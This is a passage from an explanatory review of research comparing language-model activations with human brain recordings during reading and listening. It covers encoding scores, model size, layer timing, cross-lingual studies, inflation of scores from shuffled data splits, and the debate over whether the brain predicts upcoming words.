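| Recordings from the language network | People | Noise ceiling | Share of ceiling | Raw correlation | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading short passages | 10 | 0.32 | about 100% | about 0.32 | 10% |
| ECoG, reading single sentences | 5 | 0.17 | about 100% | about 0.17 | 3% |
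| fMRI, listening to stories | 5 | 0.20 | 32% | about 0.06 | 0.4% |

The paper became known for its two scores near 100%, but even in those cases the model left at least 90% of the variation in the recordings unexplained. The model did worst on the stories, the only recordings in which people had to follow events for several minutes. Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that language models mainly capture whether nearby words fit together and lack the longer context a story requires.

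Transformers generally did better than older recurrent networks, and GloVe did poorly on all three datasets. A model that scored well on one dataset tended to score well on the others. The correlation across models was 0.50 between the passages and the ECoG sentences, and 0.63 between the passages and the stories.

### Next-word prediction and untrained networks

Models that were better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles also had higher brain scores (*r* = 0.44). Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. Models that were better at next-word prediction also predicted more accurately how long 179 people took to read each word of a story (*r* = 0.67). Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that evolution and learning have optimised the brain's language system for prediction too.

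This is a large conclusion to draw from a correlation of 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between models and was not significant for the ECoG recordings alone. The models also differed in size, design and training text. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers another explanation, that next-word prediction happens to be a good way to discover general features of language. Such features would help predict brain responses whether or not the brain itself predicts words.

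Schrimpf and colleagues also tested untrained versions of all 43 models, with random weights. The untrained GPT-2 XL still reached about 51% of the ceiling, averaged over the three datasets. An untrained network has learned nothing about grammar or the world, so a score of this size cannot be evidence of a world model.

The number of activations does not explain the result, since giving each word a random vector with as many numbers as GPT-2 XL has activations produced a score below 15%. The researchers suggest that an untrained transformer still blends each word's vector with those of earlier words, producing a rough summary of the recent text. Training raised scores by 53% on average, mostly for the passages. For the other two datasets, it sometimes made no difference or lowered scores.

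They took this as a sign that the transformer's architecture already suits language, much as evolution may have prepared the cortex for it. Simple properties of the sentences might also produce a high score, a possibility that later re-analyses have examined. Models also do not need the enormous training sets of commercial systems to predict brain responses well. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024), Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT-2 came close to its best scores after training on 100 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters in ten years.

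### Signals before a word begins

*Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) reports a similar result from a much larger group. Across many models, similarity to the brain depended mainly on how well a model could predict words from their context. The study recorded 102 people reading 400 unconnected sentences, using fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head with millisecond timing.

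Both studies infer prediction in the brain from differences between models. Goldstein and colleagues looked for it directly in ECoG recordings of nine patients listening to a podcast. They first asked 50 other people to guess every word of the podcast from the ten words before it. These people were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". GPT-2 tended to give higher probabilities to the words that more people guessed correctly (*r* = 0.79).

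The patients only listened, yet a word's static embedding predicted the brain signal up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. One explanation is that the listener's brain was already preparing for the word. Another is that neighbouring words are related. If "monkeys" follows a sentence about bait and cameras, its embedding carries some information about those earlier words, and the brain is still responding to them.

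Goldstein and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation. They replaced the embeddings with arbitrary vectors that contain no similarities between words, and removed word pairs that occurred more than once. The upcoming word still helped to predict the signal, and it added information beyond what the previous word's vector provided. Critics have since disputed whether such controls remove every dependency between neighbouring words.

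The cases where GPT-2 predicted the wrong word are more informative, because the predicted and spoken words differ. The signal carried information about the predicted word before the spoken word began, and about the word the patient heard afterwards. Activity was also higher about 400 milliseconds after a surprising word than after an expected one.

GPT-2's activations, which vary with a word's context, predicted the signal at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 where static embeddings had failed. When the researchers averaged the activations for every occurrence of a word such as "monkey", the advantage over static embeddings disappeared. Swapping the activations between occurrences of the same word also made the predictions substantially worse. The brain's response to a word therefore varies with context, and GPT-2's activations partly match that variation. Goldstein and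 colleagues present prediction, surprise and sensitivity to context as three principles that brains and language models share, but they accept that the two process words by different internal mechanisms.

### Larger models

GPT-2 XL is small by current standards, so later studies tested whether larger models predict brain responses better. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) found that they do, using fMRI recordings of three people. Correlations rose by about 15% between models with 125 million and 30 billion parameters. The rise was logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same amount.

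In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in ECoG recordings. They tested four families of models, from an 82-million-parameter GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B, on 160 electrodes in eight patients. Each test set was an unbroken tenth of a 30-minute podcast. Scores levelled off at around 7 billion parameters, and the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B did worse than smaller ones.

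Larger models are often trained on more text, so Hong and colleagues isolated the effect of size by comparing four GPT-Neo models trained on the same text, with between 125 million and 20 billion parameters. Each of the three larger models predicted brain responses better than the smallest at about a third of the electrodes. The largest did significantly better in four of five brain regions, all but the temporal pole, which had only six electrodes.

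Because larger models have more activations, Hong and colleagues also compressed every model's activations to the same number. Scores still rose logarithmically with model size, but they were much lower. Their main measure takes each electrode's best result across all layers and time lags, which slightly favours models with more layers. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the plateau may not hold for models from 2026.

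### Layers and the timing of responses

Middle layers usually predict brain responses best. This is some evidence against the idea that next-word prediction alone explains the match, because a model's predictions are most accurate at the last layer. In the smallest GPT-Neo model that Hong and colleagues tested, the best layer was about three quarters of the way through. In the largest, most electrodes were best predicted by a layer in the first quarter.

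Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, asked whether the order of a language model's layers matches the order of events in the brain. For each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, they found the time lag at which an encoding model best predicted the brain signal. The orders would match if, for example, layer 5 predicted the signal best soon after a word begins and layer 45 did so later.

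They then correlated the layer number with its best lag, using the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly.

| Region | Electrodes | Correlation between layer and best lag |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex | 28 | no clear pattern |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
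| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

These correlations are much higher than any brain score, but they measure how closely the layers follow the right order in reaching their peaks, not how well any layer predicts the signal. A correlation of 0.92 means the order is nearly right. The pattern also appeared with Llama 2. The early and late layers each carried information about the signal that the best middle layer lacked.

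The result is evidence of a similar sequence, but any system that first identifies a word and then relates it to the rest of the sentence would produce early activity that depends on the word and later activity that depends on context. The three ECoG studies also appear to use the same podcast and many of the same electrodes, so their findings on prediction, size and timing rest largely on one small group of patients.

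fMRI has not shown a matching order across brain regions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used recordings of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They found the best layer of multilingual BERT for each of 416 brain regions. If depth in the model corresponded to depth of processing in the brain, early layers should fit auditory areas and later layers should fit areas that integrate meaning. They found no such progression in any of the languages. Most pairs of layers predicted most regions about equally well, although the activations themselves changed considerably from layer to layer.

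GPT-2 gave similar results. The layers of Mistral 7B differed more, but again showed no progression from sensory to higher areas. These results count against the simpler idea that each stage of the model corresponds to a different brain area. They don't directly contradict the ECoG finding, because fMRI is too slow to separate events a few hundred milliseconds apart.

### From one language to another

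Nearly all the early studies used English. If a language model's activations match something general about understanding language, the match should appear in other languages too. De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2025) reported that encoding models transfer across 21 languages, meaning an encoding model fitted to brain responses in some languages can predict brain responses in another. Part of their study had only two or three participants per language.

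*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used the same *Little Prince* recordings as Yang and colleagues to study why models predict brain responses better in some languages than in others. It mainly compared Llama-2-7B, whose training text was about 90% English, with Baichuan2-7B, a model of the same size and design whose training text was about 55% Chinese. The table gives raw correlations, with the share of the noise ceiling in brackets.

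| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.213 (85%) | 0.117 (50%) | 0.171 (70%) |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.149 (59%) | 0.198 (85%) | 0.131 (54%) |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 0.208 (83%) | 0.191 (82%) | 0.197 (81%) |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.172 (69%) | 0.153 (65%) | 0.161 (66%) |
| Noise ceiling | 0.251 | 0.234 | 0.243 |

Each of the first two models did best in the language that dominated its training. English therefore has no special relationship with the brain, and earlier results favoured it because the models were trained mostly on English. The Chinese model scored lowest for French, although Guo and colleagues describe its pattern as a complete reversal, with English last.

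They also fitted encoding models to one language and tested them on another. Models fitted to English kept 73% of their performance on French and 52% on Chinese, which is consistent with English being grammatically closer to French than to Chinese. Scores fell more steeply with grammatical distance in the inferior frontal gyrus than in posterior temporal areas. But this trend is based on only three languages, each recorded by a different laboratory.

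Yang and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the match mainly to word meanings, which persist from layer to layer. This is how they explain the substantial overlap they found between the regions that multilingual BERT predicted in the three languages. FastText, a static embedding, predicted the brain as well as multilingual BERT or better in all three languages. In 46 regions, BERT's last layer explained variance that its input vectors could not, so context did add something. The conditions were unfavourable to context, however, because the story is simple and BERT received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average.

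The two accounts can be reconciled because Guo and colleagues explain differences between models, while Yang and colleagues explain similarities across languages within one multilingual model. A model must learn Chinese before its activations can represent the meanings of Chinese words. Both groups also found that multilingual models predict brain responses in all three languages.

The two studies' findings on prediction differ in the same way. Guo and colleagues found that models tended to have higher brain scores in languages whose words they predicted better (*ρ* = −0.62 between prediction error and brain score). Yang and colleagues compared the layers of a single model and found that prediction accuracy did not follow the brain scores.

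The raw scores are harder to reconcile. Guo and colleagues report correlations of 0.15 to 0.17 using multilingual BERT, while Yang and colleagues' highest average for any brain network is 0.038 using the same model. Guo and colleagues averaged over voxels in language areas, while Yang and colleagues averaged over large networks that cover the whole brain. This difference may explain part of the gap. Raw correlations depend heavily on such choices, even when the recordings and language model are the same.

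### Choosing sentences that raise or lower activity

Researchers chose the text behind all these scores without regard to the model. A stricter test is to use the encoding model to select sentences, then check whether the brain responds to them as predicted. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues did this with GPT-2 XL in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024).

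Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers averaged the response to each sentence across the left hemisphere's language network and across the five people, then predicted this average from GPT-2 XL's activations at the sentence's last token. For held-out sentences, the predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.56.

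They then predicted the response to each of about 1.8 million sentences from large collections of text. They picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses ("drive" sentences, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will") and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences, such as "We were sitting on the couch"). Three new people read all 500, mixed in with the original 1,000.

Compared with the original sentences, the drive sentences raised the response by 85.7% and the suppress sentences lowered it by 97.5%. These shifts were more modest relative to the spread of responses to individual sentences, at 0.27 and 0.29 standard deviations. When four other people read the sentences grouped by type, the drive sentences raised the response by only 12.9% and the suppress sentences lowered it by 56.6%. The direction was the same in both experiments, but the size of the effect evidently depends on the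 design.

The researchers also compared predicted and measured responses sentence by sentence in the first three new participants. They estimated the best possible correlation by adding realistic differences between people to the model's predictions.

| Sentences | Raw correlation | Best possible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 77% |
| All 1,500 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 69% |

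The raw correlation is higher across all 1,500 sentences because the added sentences produce extreme responses, and a wider range of responses is easier to predict. The correlation of 0.30 for ordinary sentences better reflects everyday accuracy and corresponds to 9% of the variance.

This is stronger evidence than a high score on familiar material, because a relationship that held only in the original 1,000 sentences would probably have failed with new people and sentences unlike those in the training data. The method worked only partly when the researchers altered random sentences step by step to push the predicted response up or down. The sentences meant to raise activity did so by 57% in two people, but those meant to lower it did not. Many of the altered sentences resembled lists of words, which were absent from the encoding model's training data.

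Using GPT-2 XL to control brain responses does not show that the model and the brain work in the same way. Someone can control their blood sugar with a chart of how much each food raises it, even though the chart does not work like the digestive system. Tuckute and colleagues changed the sentences that people read, not the activations in the model or the processes in the brain. Activations from BERT-large also predicted the responses well, so the success does not depend on GPT-2's left-to-right processing.

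They also controlled only a single average, which measures how strongly the language network responds but not what it represents. Much of the variation in this average was related to how unusual a sentence was. Responses were stronger to sentences to which GPT-2 XL assigned low probability (*r* = −0.30 with log probability) and to those that people rated as ungrammatical or implausible. A model and a brain could both detect that a sentence is odd, but do so in different ways.

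For the same reason, a strong response is not a sign that the reader has built a rich picture of a situation. Many of the suppress sentences describe clear, ordinary scenes, such as people walking out onto a balcony, and the language network responded less to sentences that were easy to visualise. Zhang and colleagues argue that claims about mechanism need behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence as well as successful prediction. Here, researchers would have to identify a computation in the model, work out what it implies for the brain, and find a case where a rival computation implies something different.

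## How much of the match between models and brains survives controls?

The fMRI signal takes several seconds to rise and fall, and a person's attention drifts, so scans taken a few seconds apart tend to resemble each other more than scans taken minutes apart, regardless of the text. This effect, called temporal autocorrelation, can produce a high brain score for a model that captures nothing about language.

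### How a shuffled split inflates a score

The size of the problem depends on how researchers choose the test data. In a shuffled split, they pick test samples at random, so the first and third sentences of a four-sentence passage may end up in the training data and the second in the test data. A model can then score well merely by representing neighbouring moments alike, because the regression can estimate the missing response from the responses on either side. In a contiguous split, researchers hold out unbroken stretches, such as whole passages or stories.

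Hadidi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* with a baseline that encodes only closeness in time. It gives each sentence its own position in a long list of numbers, then blurs the numbers within each passage so that neighbouring sentences overlap but sentences from different passages do not. The simplified example below uses invented responses, given as differences from the voxel's average.

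| Sentence | Role | Baseline's numbers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A, first | training | (1, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.6 |
| Passage A, second | test | (½, 1, ½, 0, 0, 0) | 0.9 |
| Passage A, third | training | (0, ½, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.0 |
| Passage B, first | training | (0, 0, 0, 1, ½, 0) | −0.8 |

Ridge regression with λ = 0.5 gives the first three places weights of 0.27, 0.40 and 0.53. The prediction for the test sentence is ½ × 0.27 + 0.40 + ½ × 0.53 = 0.80, the average of its neighbours' responses. This is close to the true response of 0.9, although the baseline contains no information about the words. If researchers instead hold out all of passage A, every training sentence has zeros in the first three places. The regression then leaves those weights at zero and predicts the voxel's average, so the baseline scores zero.

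### Re-analysing three sets of recordings

Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models, using shuffled splits, on three sets of recordings: fMRI for short passages, ECoG for 52 eight-word sentences, and fMRI for eight stories. Hadidi and colleagues applied the baseline to the same recordings.

With shuffled splits, the baseline matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three. GPT-2 XL never did significantly better, whether the researchers used its activations at the last token of a sentence or averaged or summed them over all the tokens. A ridge penalty, which the original study had not used, narrowed the gap on the passages but did not reverse it.

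Two models with similar scores might still predict different parts of the signal. To measure the overlap, the researchers also fitted a regression with both sets of numbers. Suppose GPT-2 XL alone explains 10% of the variance, the baseline explains 12%, and the two together explain 13.5%. GPT-2 XL then adds 1.5 points to the baseline, or 15% of what it explains alone, so the baseline accounts for the other 85%. In the actual data, the baseline accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained for the passages, over 50% for the sentences and nearly 100% for the stories.

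Some of this shared variance probably comes from language, since neighbouring sentences usually have related content. However, these recordings cannot separate the effect of related content from the effect of closeness in time.

With contiguous splits, the baseline fell to zero, as it must. GPT-2 XL's scores also fell but remained significantly above zero. Several of the original conclusions did not survive:

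- Transformers that read only from left to right, such as GPT-2, no longer consistently beat those that use the text on both sides of a word, or recurrent networks.
- A model's score on one set of recordings no longer reliably indicated its score on another. Once the researchers left out static embeddings, only one of nine correlations between datasets was significant.
- Among the 34 contextual models for which the original study had measured next-word prediction, better prediction did not reliably go with higher brain scores. The correlation was significant only when static embeddings, which do badly at both, were included in the comparison.

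One of the original findings held on all three datasets, since every contextual model predicted the recordings better than the static embeddings did.

Shuffling also changed which layers looked best. On the passages, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored best with contiguous ones. The two patterns were negatively correlated across the 48 layers (−0.60 to −0.86). Researchers therefore cannot correct for shuffling by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

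The comparison between models also depends on which tokens are used. When the researchers used only the activations at each sentence's last token, a full stop, left-to-right transformers significantly beat bidirectional ones in 51% of pairings, even with contiguous splits. When they averaged or summed the activations over the whole sentence, this fell to less than 10%.

### Position and word rate

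A contiguous split prevents leaks between neighbouring samples, but simple properties of the text can still predict brain responses. Hadidi and colleagues built a second baseline from position and word rate. For the passages, it encodes each sentence's position in its passage and its number of words. For the eight-word sentences, it encodes only each word's position, because sentence length never varies. For the stories, it encodes the time since the story began, up to a limit, and the number of words in the text for each scan.

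This baseline did about as well as static embeddings on the passages, rivalled the contextual models on the sentences, and beat them on the stories. The researchers then measured how much of GPT-2 XL's performance the baseline could account for. They added GloVe, a static embedding, to the baseline only for the passages, because it did not improve predictions for the sentences or stories.

| Recordings | Baseline | Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance | Where adding GPT-2 XL significantly helped |
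|---|---|---|---|
| Passages (fMRI) | position, word rate and GloVe | over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
| Sentences (ECoG) | position | over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories (fMRI) | position and word rate | nearly 100% | no regions |

Three other language models gave similar results. The share for the stories is the least reliable because its denominator, the variance that GPT-2 XL explained, was close to zero.

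In the ECoG recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word of a sentence to the last. The original study of those recordings linked this rise to the construction of meaning, so word position may be more than a nuisance variable. A baseline that counts words can therefore predict a response to meaning without representing any meaning. This makes the recordings a poor test of what a language model shares with the brain, but it does not prove that the model and the brain share nothing.

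The result for the untrained GPT-2 XL is clearer. Position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the variance the model explained, and adding the network to these two features did not significantly improve predictions anywhere. Schrimpf and colleagues had taken the untrained model's high score as a sign that the transformer's architecture suits language.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) explains how a network with random weights encodes these properties. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector to each token according to its position. Even when these vectors are random, sentences at the same position in their passages receive similar ones.

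Summing a model's activations over a sentence encodes the sentence's length because each layer contains a function that turns inputs averaging zero into outputs with a positive average. If this function adds 0.1 to a typical activation at every token, the sum is about 1 for ten tokens and 2 for twenty, so a linear regression can recover the length.

The re-analysis also weakens the evidence that GPT-2 needs only as much text as a child encounters to match the brain. Hosseini and colleagues found this using shuffled splits of the same passages, and with those splits, a baseline trained on no text does as well as the fully trained GPT-2 XL.

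### How far the criticism reaches

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three datasets and stress that many studies avoid the errors. They found eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly said so. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one used shuffled splits. The three datasets are also small, which puts large models at a disadvantage because they overfit more easily. Many newer studies record each person for hours or record far more people.

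Results on other recordings are more favourable to language models. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), in *LITcoder*, found that shuffling also inflated scores in two other fMRI datasets of people listening to stories. Scores fell when the researchers used contiguous splits, and fell again when they left a gap between the training and test data. But in these datasets and a third, small language models still predicted the language network better than word rate or static embeddings did.

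The podcast study by Hong and colleagues also used contiguous splits. At every layer, their smallest GPT-Neo model predicted the signal significantly better than the same network with random weights. It also did much better than static embeddings and features of the speech sound. Training therefore contributes something these baselines lack, at least in these recordings.

Position remains a concern in long stories. Antonello and colleagues found that the fMRI signal drifts during roughly the first 100 seconds of a story, and removed that part from their test data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the match with fMRI recordings requires a model trained on human language, whereas a timing artefact alone would not require one. But the match also depends on the model's encoding of position. This could be because word order affects the brain's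 response, or because position itself predicts part of the fMRI signal.

### Good predictors learn generally useful features

The correlation between how well a model predicts the next word and its brain score does not hold in the three re-analysed datasets, but larger studies with longer stories often find it. Hong and colleagues, for example, found that larger models predicted both the podcast's words and the brain signal better. Even a reliable correlation would not establish whether the brain itself predicts words.

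In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth tested the alternative explanation that next-word prediction teaches models generally useful features of language. They took 97 sets of features from static embeddings, language models, translation models and programs that label parts of speech, and compared how well each set predicted fMRI recordings of five people listening to podcast stories. As in earlier work, feature sets that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (*r* = 0.85).

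They then measured how general each feature set was. For each set, they extracted the 20 numbers from a word's static embedding that were most useful for reproducing it, and tested how well these numbers reproduced the other 96 sets. Generality correlated with brain scores at 0.86, statistically indistinguishable from the figure for next-word prediction. The ability to reproduce features from an English-to-German translation model correlated with brain scores at 0.78. If such a correlation showed that the brain predicts the next word, it would also show that the brain translates into German, but none of the five people spoke fluent German.

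Middle layers fit brain recordings better than the last layer does, which also suggests that the brain does not represent predictions of the next word in a form like the model's output. The last layer might still do better in some part of the brain, so Antonello and Huth combined GPT-2 Small's ninth layer, which fitted best overall, with its twelfth and last. If the brain did represent predictions in that form, adding the last layer should have improved the fit somewhere, but it explained no significant additional variance in any part of the brain.

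Merlin and Toneva (2022) tried to hold prediction constant in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Training GPT-2 models on other parts of the chapter improved their brain scores, while scrambling the word order lowered them. The researchers chose a stage of the extra training at which scrambling reduced next-word accuracy by about the same amount in the trained and original models.

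Scrambling leaves the individual words unchanged, so neither the words nor prediction accuracy should make brain scores fall more for one model than for the other. Yet in two language areas, they fell more for the trained models. The paper suggests that these areas respond to meaning that depends on combinations of words. The method assumes that brain scores rise linearly with prediction accuracy, which is only roughly true.

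None of this shows that the brain doesn't predict. It might predict meanings instead of words, or use prediction to learn language without keeping each prediction in a form that fMRI can detect. Antonello and Huth find such hypotheses plausible but ask their defenders to say what result would count against them.

### Word vectors and the signal before a word

Goldstein and colleagues found more direct evidence that an upcoming word's vector predicted the brain signal. The effect was stronger for predictable words. Researchers continued to disagree about whether the brain was preparing for the word or still responding to related words before it.

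Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, analyzed MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. An upcoming word's vector predicted brain activity before the word began, and did so better for predictable words. The researchers then repeated the analysis, replacing the brain signal first with the static vectors of the words at each moment and then with the loudness and frequencies of the speech, neither of which can predict anything. The upcoming word's vector predicted both the earlier word vectors and the earlier sound, again better for predictable words. The same effects appeared in the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

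The control that uses arbitrary vectors and removes repeated word pairs does not solve the problem. If a story contains "the dog", "a dog" and "his dog" once each, all three remain, so a regression can still learn that a short word tends to come before "dog". In tests by Schönmann and colleagues, arbitrary vectors predicted the preceding sound even without repeated pairs.

Another control removes the part of each word's vector that the previous word's vector can predict. The adjusted vectors no longer predicted earlier vectors, but they still predicted earlier sounds. An adjusted vector still identifies its word, so a regression can relearn what usually comes before that word. A regression could predict brain responses in the same way.

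A second MEG dataset supports this explanation. Its 27 listeners heard computer-generated speech designed to limit how neighbouring sounds blend together. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the sound and the brain recordings. However, this dataset had less than a tenth as much data per person, which could also explain its absence from the brain recordings.

*Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) reports that activations from Whisper, a speech-recognition model, predicted the brain signal before a word began when the model's input included the preceding 200 milliseconds of audio. When the input started at the word itself, this early peak in prediction accuracy disappeared.

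Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They removed the influence of the eight previous words from each vector, and the early effect barely changed. They took this as evidence against the explanation based on neighbouring words. The tests on speech sound now call that inference into question.

Their other test does not depend on that dispute. If the brain activates a word in advance, a regression fitted to the brain's response after the word begins should also work on the signal before it. They fitted one to the signal 300 milliseconds after word onset, when the response was strongest. Before the word began, it worked for at most about the last 400 milliseconds. This result disappeared when they removed the part of the earlier signal that the later signal could predict, but the ordinary early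 effect remained.

The test assumes that a predicted word and a heard word produce similar activity. This assumption may be too strict, since even the response to a heard word changes quickly. Azizpour and colleagues also had few participants, with the same three MEG listeners as Schönmann and colleagues and the nine podcast patients.

### The case for prediction

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, analysed fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to short stories. Adding representations of upcoming words to a language model's activations improved predictions of brain responses. In a similar analysis with MEG and ECoG, Azizpour and colleagues found that the next word's vector helped only after about 250 milliseconds, when the listener had usually begun to hear that word. Vectors for previous words helped straight away. Each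 fMRI scan covered about eight words, so the fMRI result may reflect expectations about the general topic instead of particular words.

Defenders can also cite Goldstein and colleagues' finding that the early brain signal reflected GPT-2's guess even when the guess was wrong. But GPT-2 derives its guess from the previous words, so the signal that the guess predicts may be the brain's response to those words.

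The best evidence for prediction comes from experiments that do not use encoding models. People read predictable words faster. *Probing Prediction‐Related Processes in Language Using an EEG Word Stem Completion Paradigm* (Chiu, Hubbard and Federmeier, 2026) describes two brain responses. The N400, which peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins, is smaller for predictable words. A separate response at the front of the head occurs specifically when a word violates a prediction.

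Both come after the word, so they might partly reflect how easily it fits the context. In one EEG experiment, activity before a highly predictable noun revealed whether the noun referred to something animate. But the noun followed a one-second pause, which may have encouraged people to guess.

Schönmann and colleagues accept that people predict language and dispute only this use of encoding models. They suggest testing whether an upcoming word predicts the brain signal better than it predicts the stimulus, which would support prediction by the brain. They found no such difference in their MEG recordings, but ECoG might show one because it is less noisy. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) argues that encoding results need support from causal experiments. At present, the case that the brain predicts upcoming words rests mainly on the other experiments.

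### Questions to ask of a new study

- Did the researchers test on whole stories or other unbroken stretches? If they do not say how they split the data, the scores could be inflated.
- How much does the language model add to position, word rate, speech sound and static embeddings in the same regression? A higher score than each one separately is weaker evidence.
- Do differences between models or layers persist when the researchers combine tokens in another way?
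- Does a correlation across models remain without the static embeddings?
- If the study reports prediction before a word begins, does the same analysis also "find" prediction in the sound recording?
- If it decodes words from brain signals, did the decoder receive the word timings? *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026) shows that the durations of words and sentences help to identify them. Programs that had to find word onsets in EEG and MEG signals detected only 61% of them.
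- If it compares groups of people, did one group move more? Binhuraib and colleagues found lower brain scores in people who moved their heads more.

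## Does the match rest on words, sentence structure or knowledge of the world?

Even with good controls, language models predict some brain responses to stories better than word rate and static embeddings do. This remaining match could have several sources. When someone reads "The lawyer saved the author", their brain response might depend on the words, because "lawyer" has different associations from "plumber", or on the sentence structure, which determines who saved whom. It might also depend on the situation, in which the author was in danger and is now safe. Only a match that reflects the situation would suggest that a language model has something like the reader's model of the world.

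### The part of the activations that predicts the brain

Researchers can test what the match depends on by changing the text a language model receives while keeping the same brain recordings. If shuffling a sentence's words barely lowers the brain score, the score cannot depend much on word order. Kauf and colleagues used this method and concluded that word meaning contributes much more to the match than syntax does. Word combinations may still matter in some brain areas, as the *Harry Potter* experiment found for two language areas.

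Another approach is to look for the part of the activations needed to predict brain responses. An ordinary encoding model gives every voxel its own weights on thousands of activations. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, made all the voxels or electrodes share a small number of directions. With 20 directions, for example, the regression reduces each word's activations to 20 weighted sums, then predicts the response at every electrode from those sums alone.

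Paris and Finn tested five trained language models and an untrained GPT-2 on three sets of recordings: the ECoG podcast, signals from electrodes inside the brains of three people watching the film *Cars 2*, and fMRI from eight people listening to stories. Recovering the full score took only 1–3% as many directions as there were activations, or about 20 on average for the podcast. It generally took hundreds of the directions along which the activations vary most to do as well, so the two sets of directions are different. Directions they fitted to some participants also worked for a participant they had left out, but transferred only partly to other recordings.

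Brains and language models may have more than 20 features in common. The number may be small because the recordings are too coarse to reveal more, or because the models lack some of what the brain represents. The study cannot show which explanation is right. The untrained network also needed only a few directions, so the small number is not a sign of learned knowledge.

The directions give some clues about what drives the match. In all three sets of recordings, they carried more information about a word's position in its sentence and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word than the same number of directions of greatest variation did. They also carried more information about the loudness of the speech, although the models received only a transcript. Some feature of the text must vary with loudness, and the regression can use it to predict responses to sound.

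Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, tried to identify the features involved in the match. They used fMRI recordings of eight people listening to 200 varied sentences. A sparse autoencoder expressed the activations of Gemma 2 2B as combinations of features from a set of about 32,000. Training ordered the features from general to specific, so the first ones alone gave a rough version of the activations and later ones added detail. The regression also included each sentence's average surprisal, which is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the sentence's words.

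The sparse features predicted brain responses about as well as the original activations. The regressions relied mostly on the first 128 features, or 0.4% of the total. The features selected most often included those for places and scenes, emotions, people taking part in events, and sentences with few tokens. General features like these could help a reader build a model of a situation, but they identify only its type, not details such as whether the author is still in danger.

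In the frontal part of the language network, surprisal alone did relatively well, and in one area adding the sparse features did not significantly improve the match. The features added more in the temporal part. Lepori and colleagues found the same pattern in two other datasets. Much of the frontal match may therefore reflect how difficult a sentence is to process. General features could also match better because each fMRI voxel combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, which may blur finer distinctions.

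Kolling and Toneva measured how much of Llama-2-7B's match to brain responses 65 interpretable properties could explain, such as colour, motion, pleasantness and social content. Four language models rated each content word on these properties, using ten tokens of context. The ratings alone explained 0.028 of the variance in brain responses to stories, Llama-2's activations explained 0.039, and both together also explained 0.039. The shared part is therefore 0.028 + 0.039 − 0.039 = 0.028, which is 71% of what Llama-2 explained when calculated from unrounded values.

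Most of this match requires only the meanings of words in their immediate context. Some of it may require even less, because the ratings summed over each scan also encode the number of content words. The other 29% is more interesting for world models because it could reflect earlier events in the story. Llama-2 had access to far more of the story than the ten tokens used for the ratings. However, this part could also reflect grammar or any other property not among the 65 rated.

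### The same words in different roles

Most of the text in these studies comes from stories or collections of ordinary sentences, where word meaning and sentence structure vary together. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) separated the two by writing 108 sentences in six groups of 18, reusing many of the same words within each group. One group starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and includes a version in which the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

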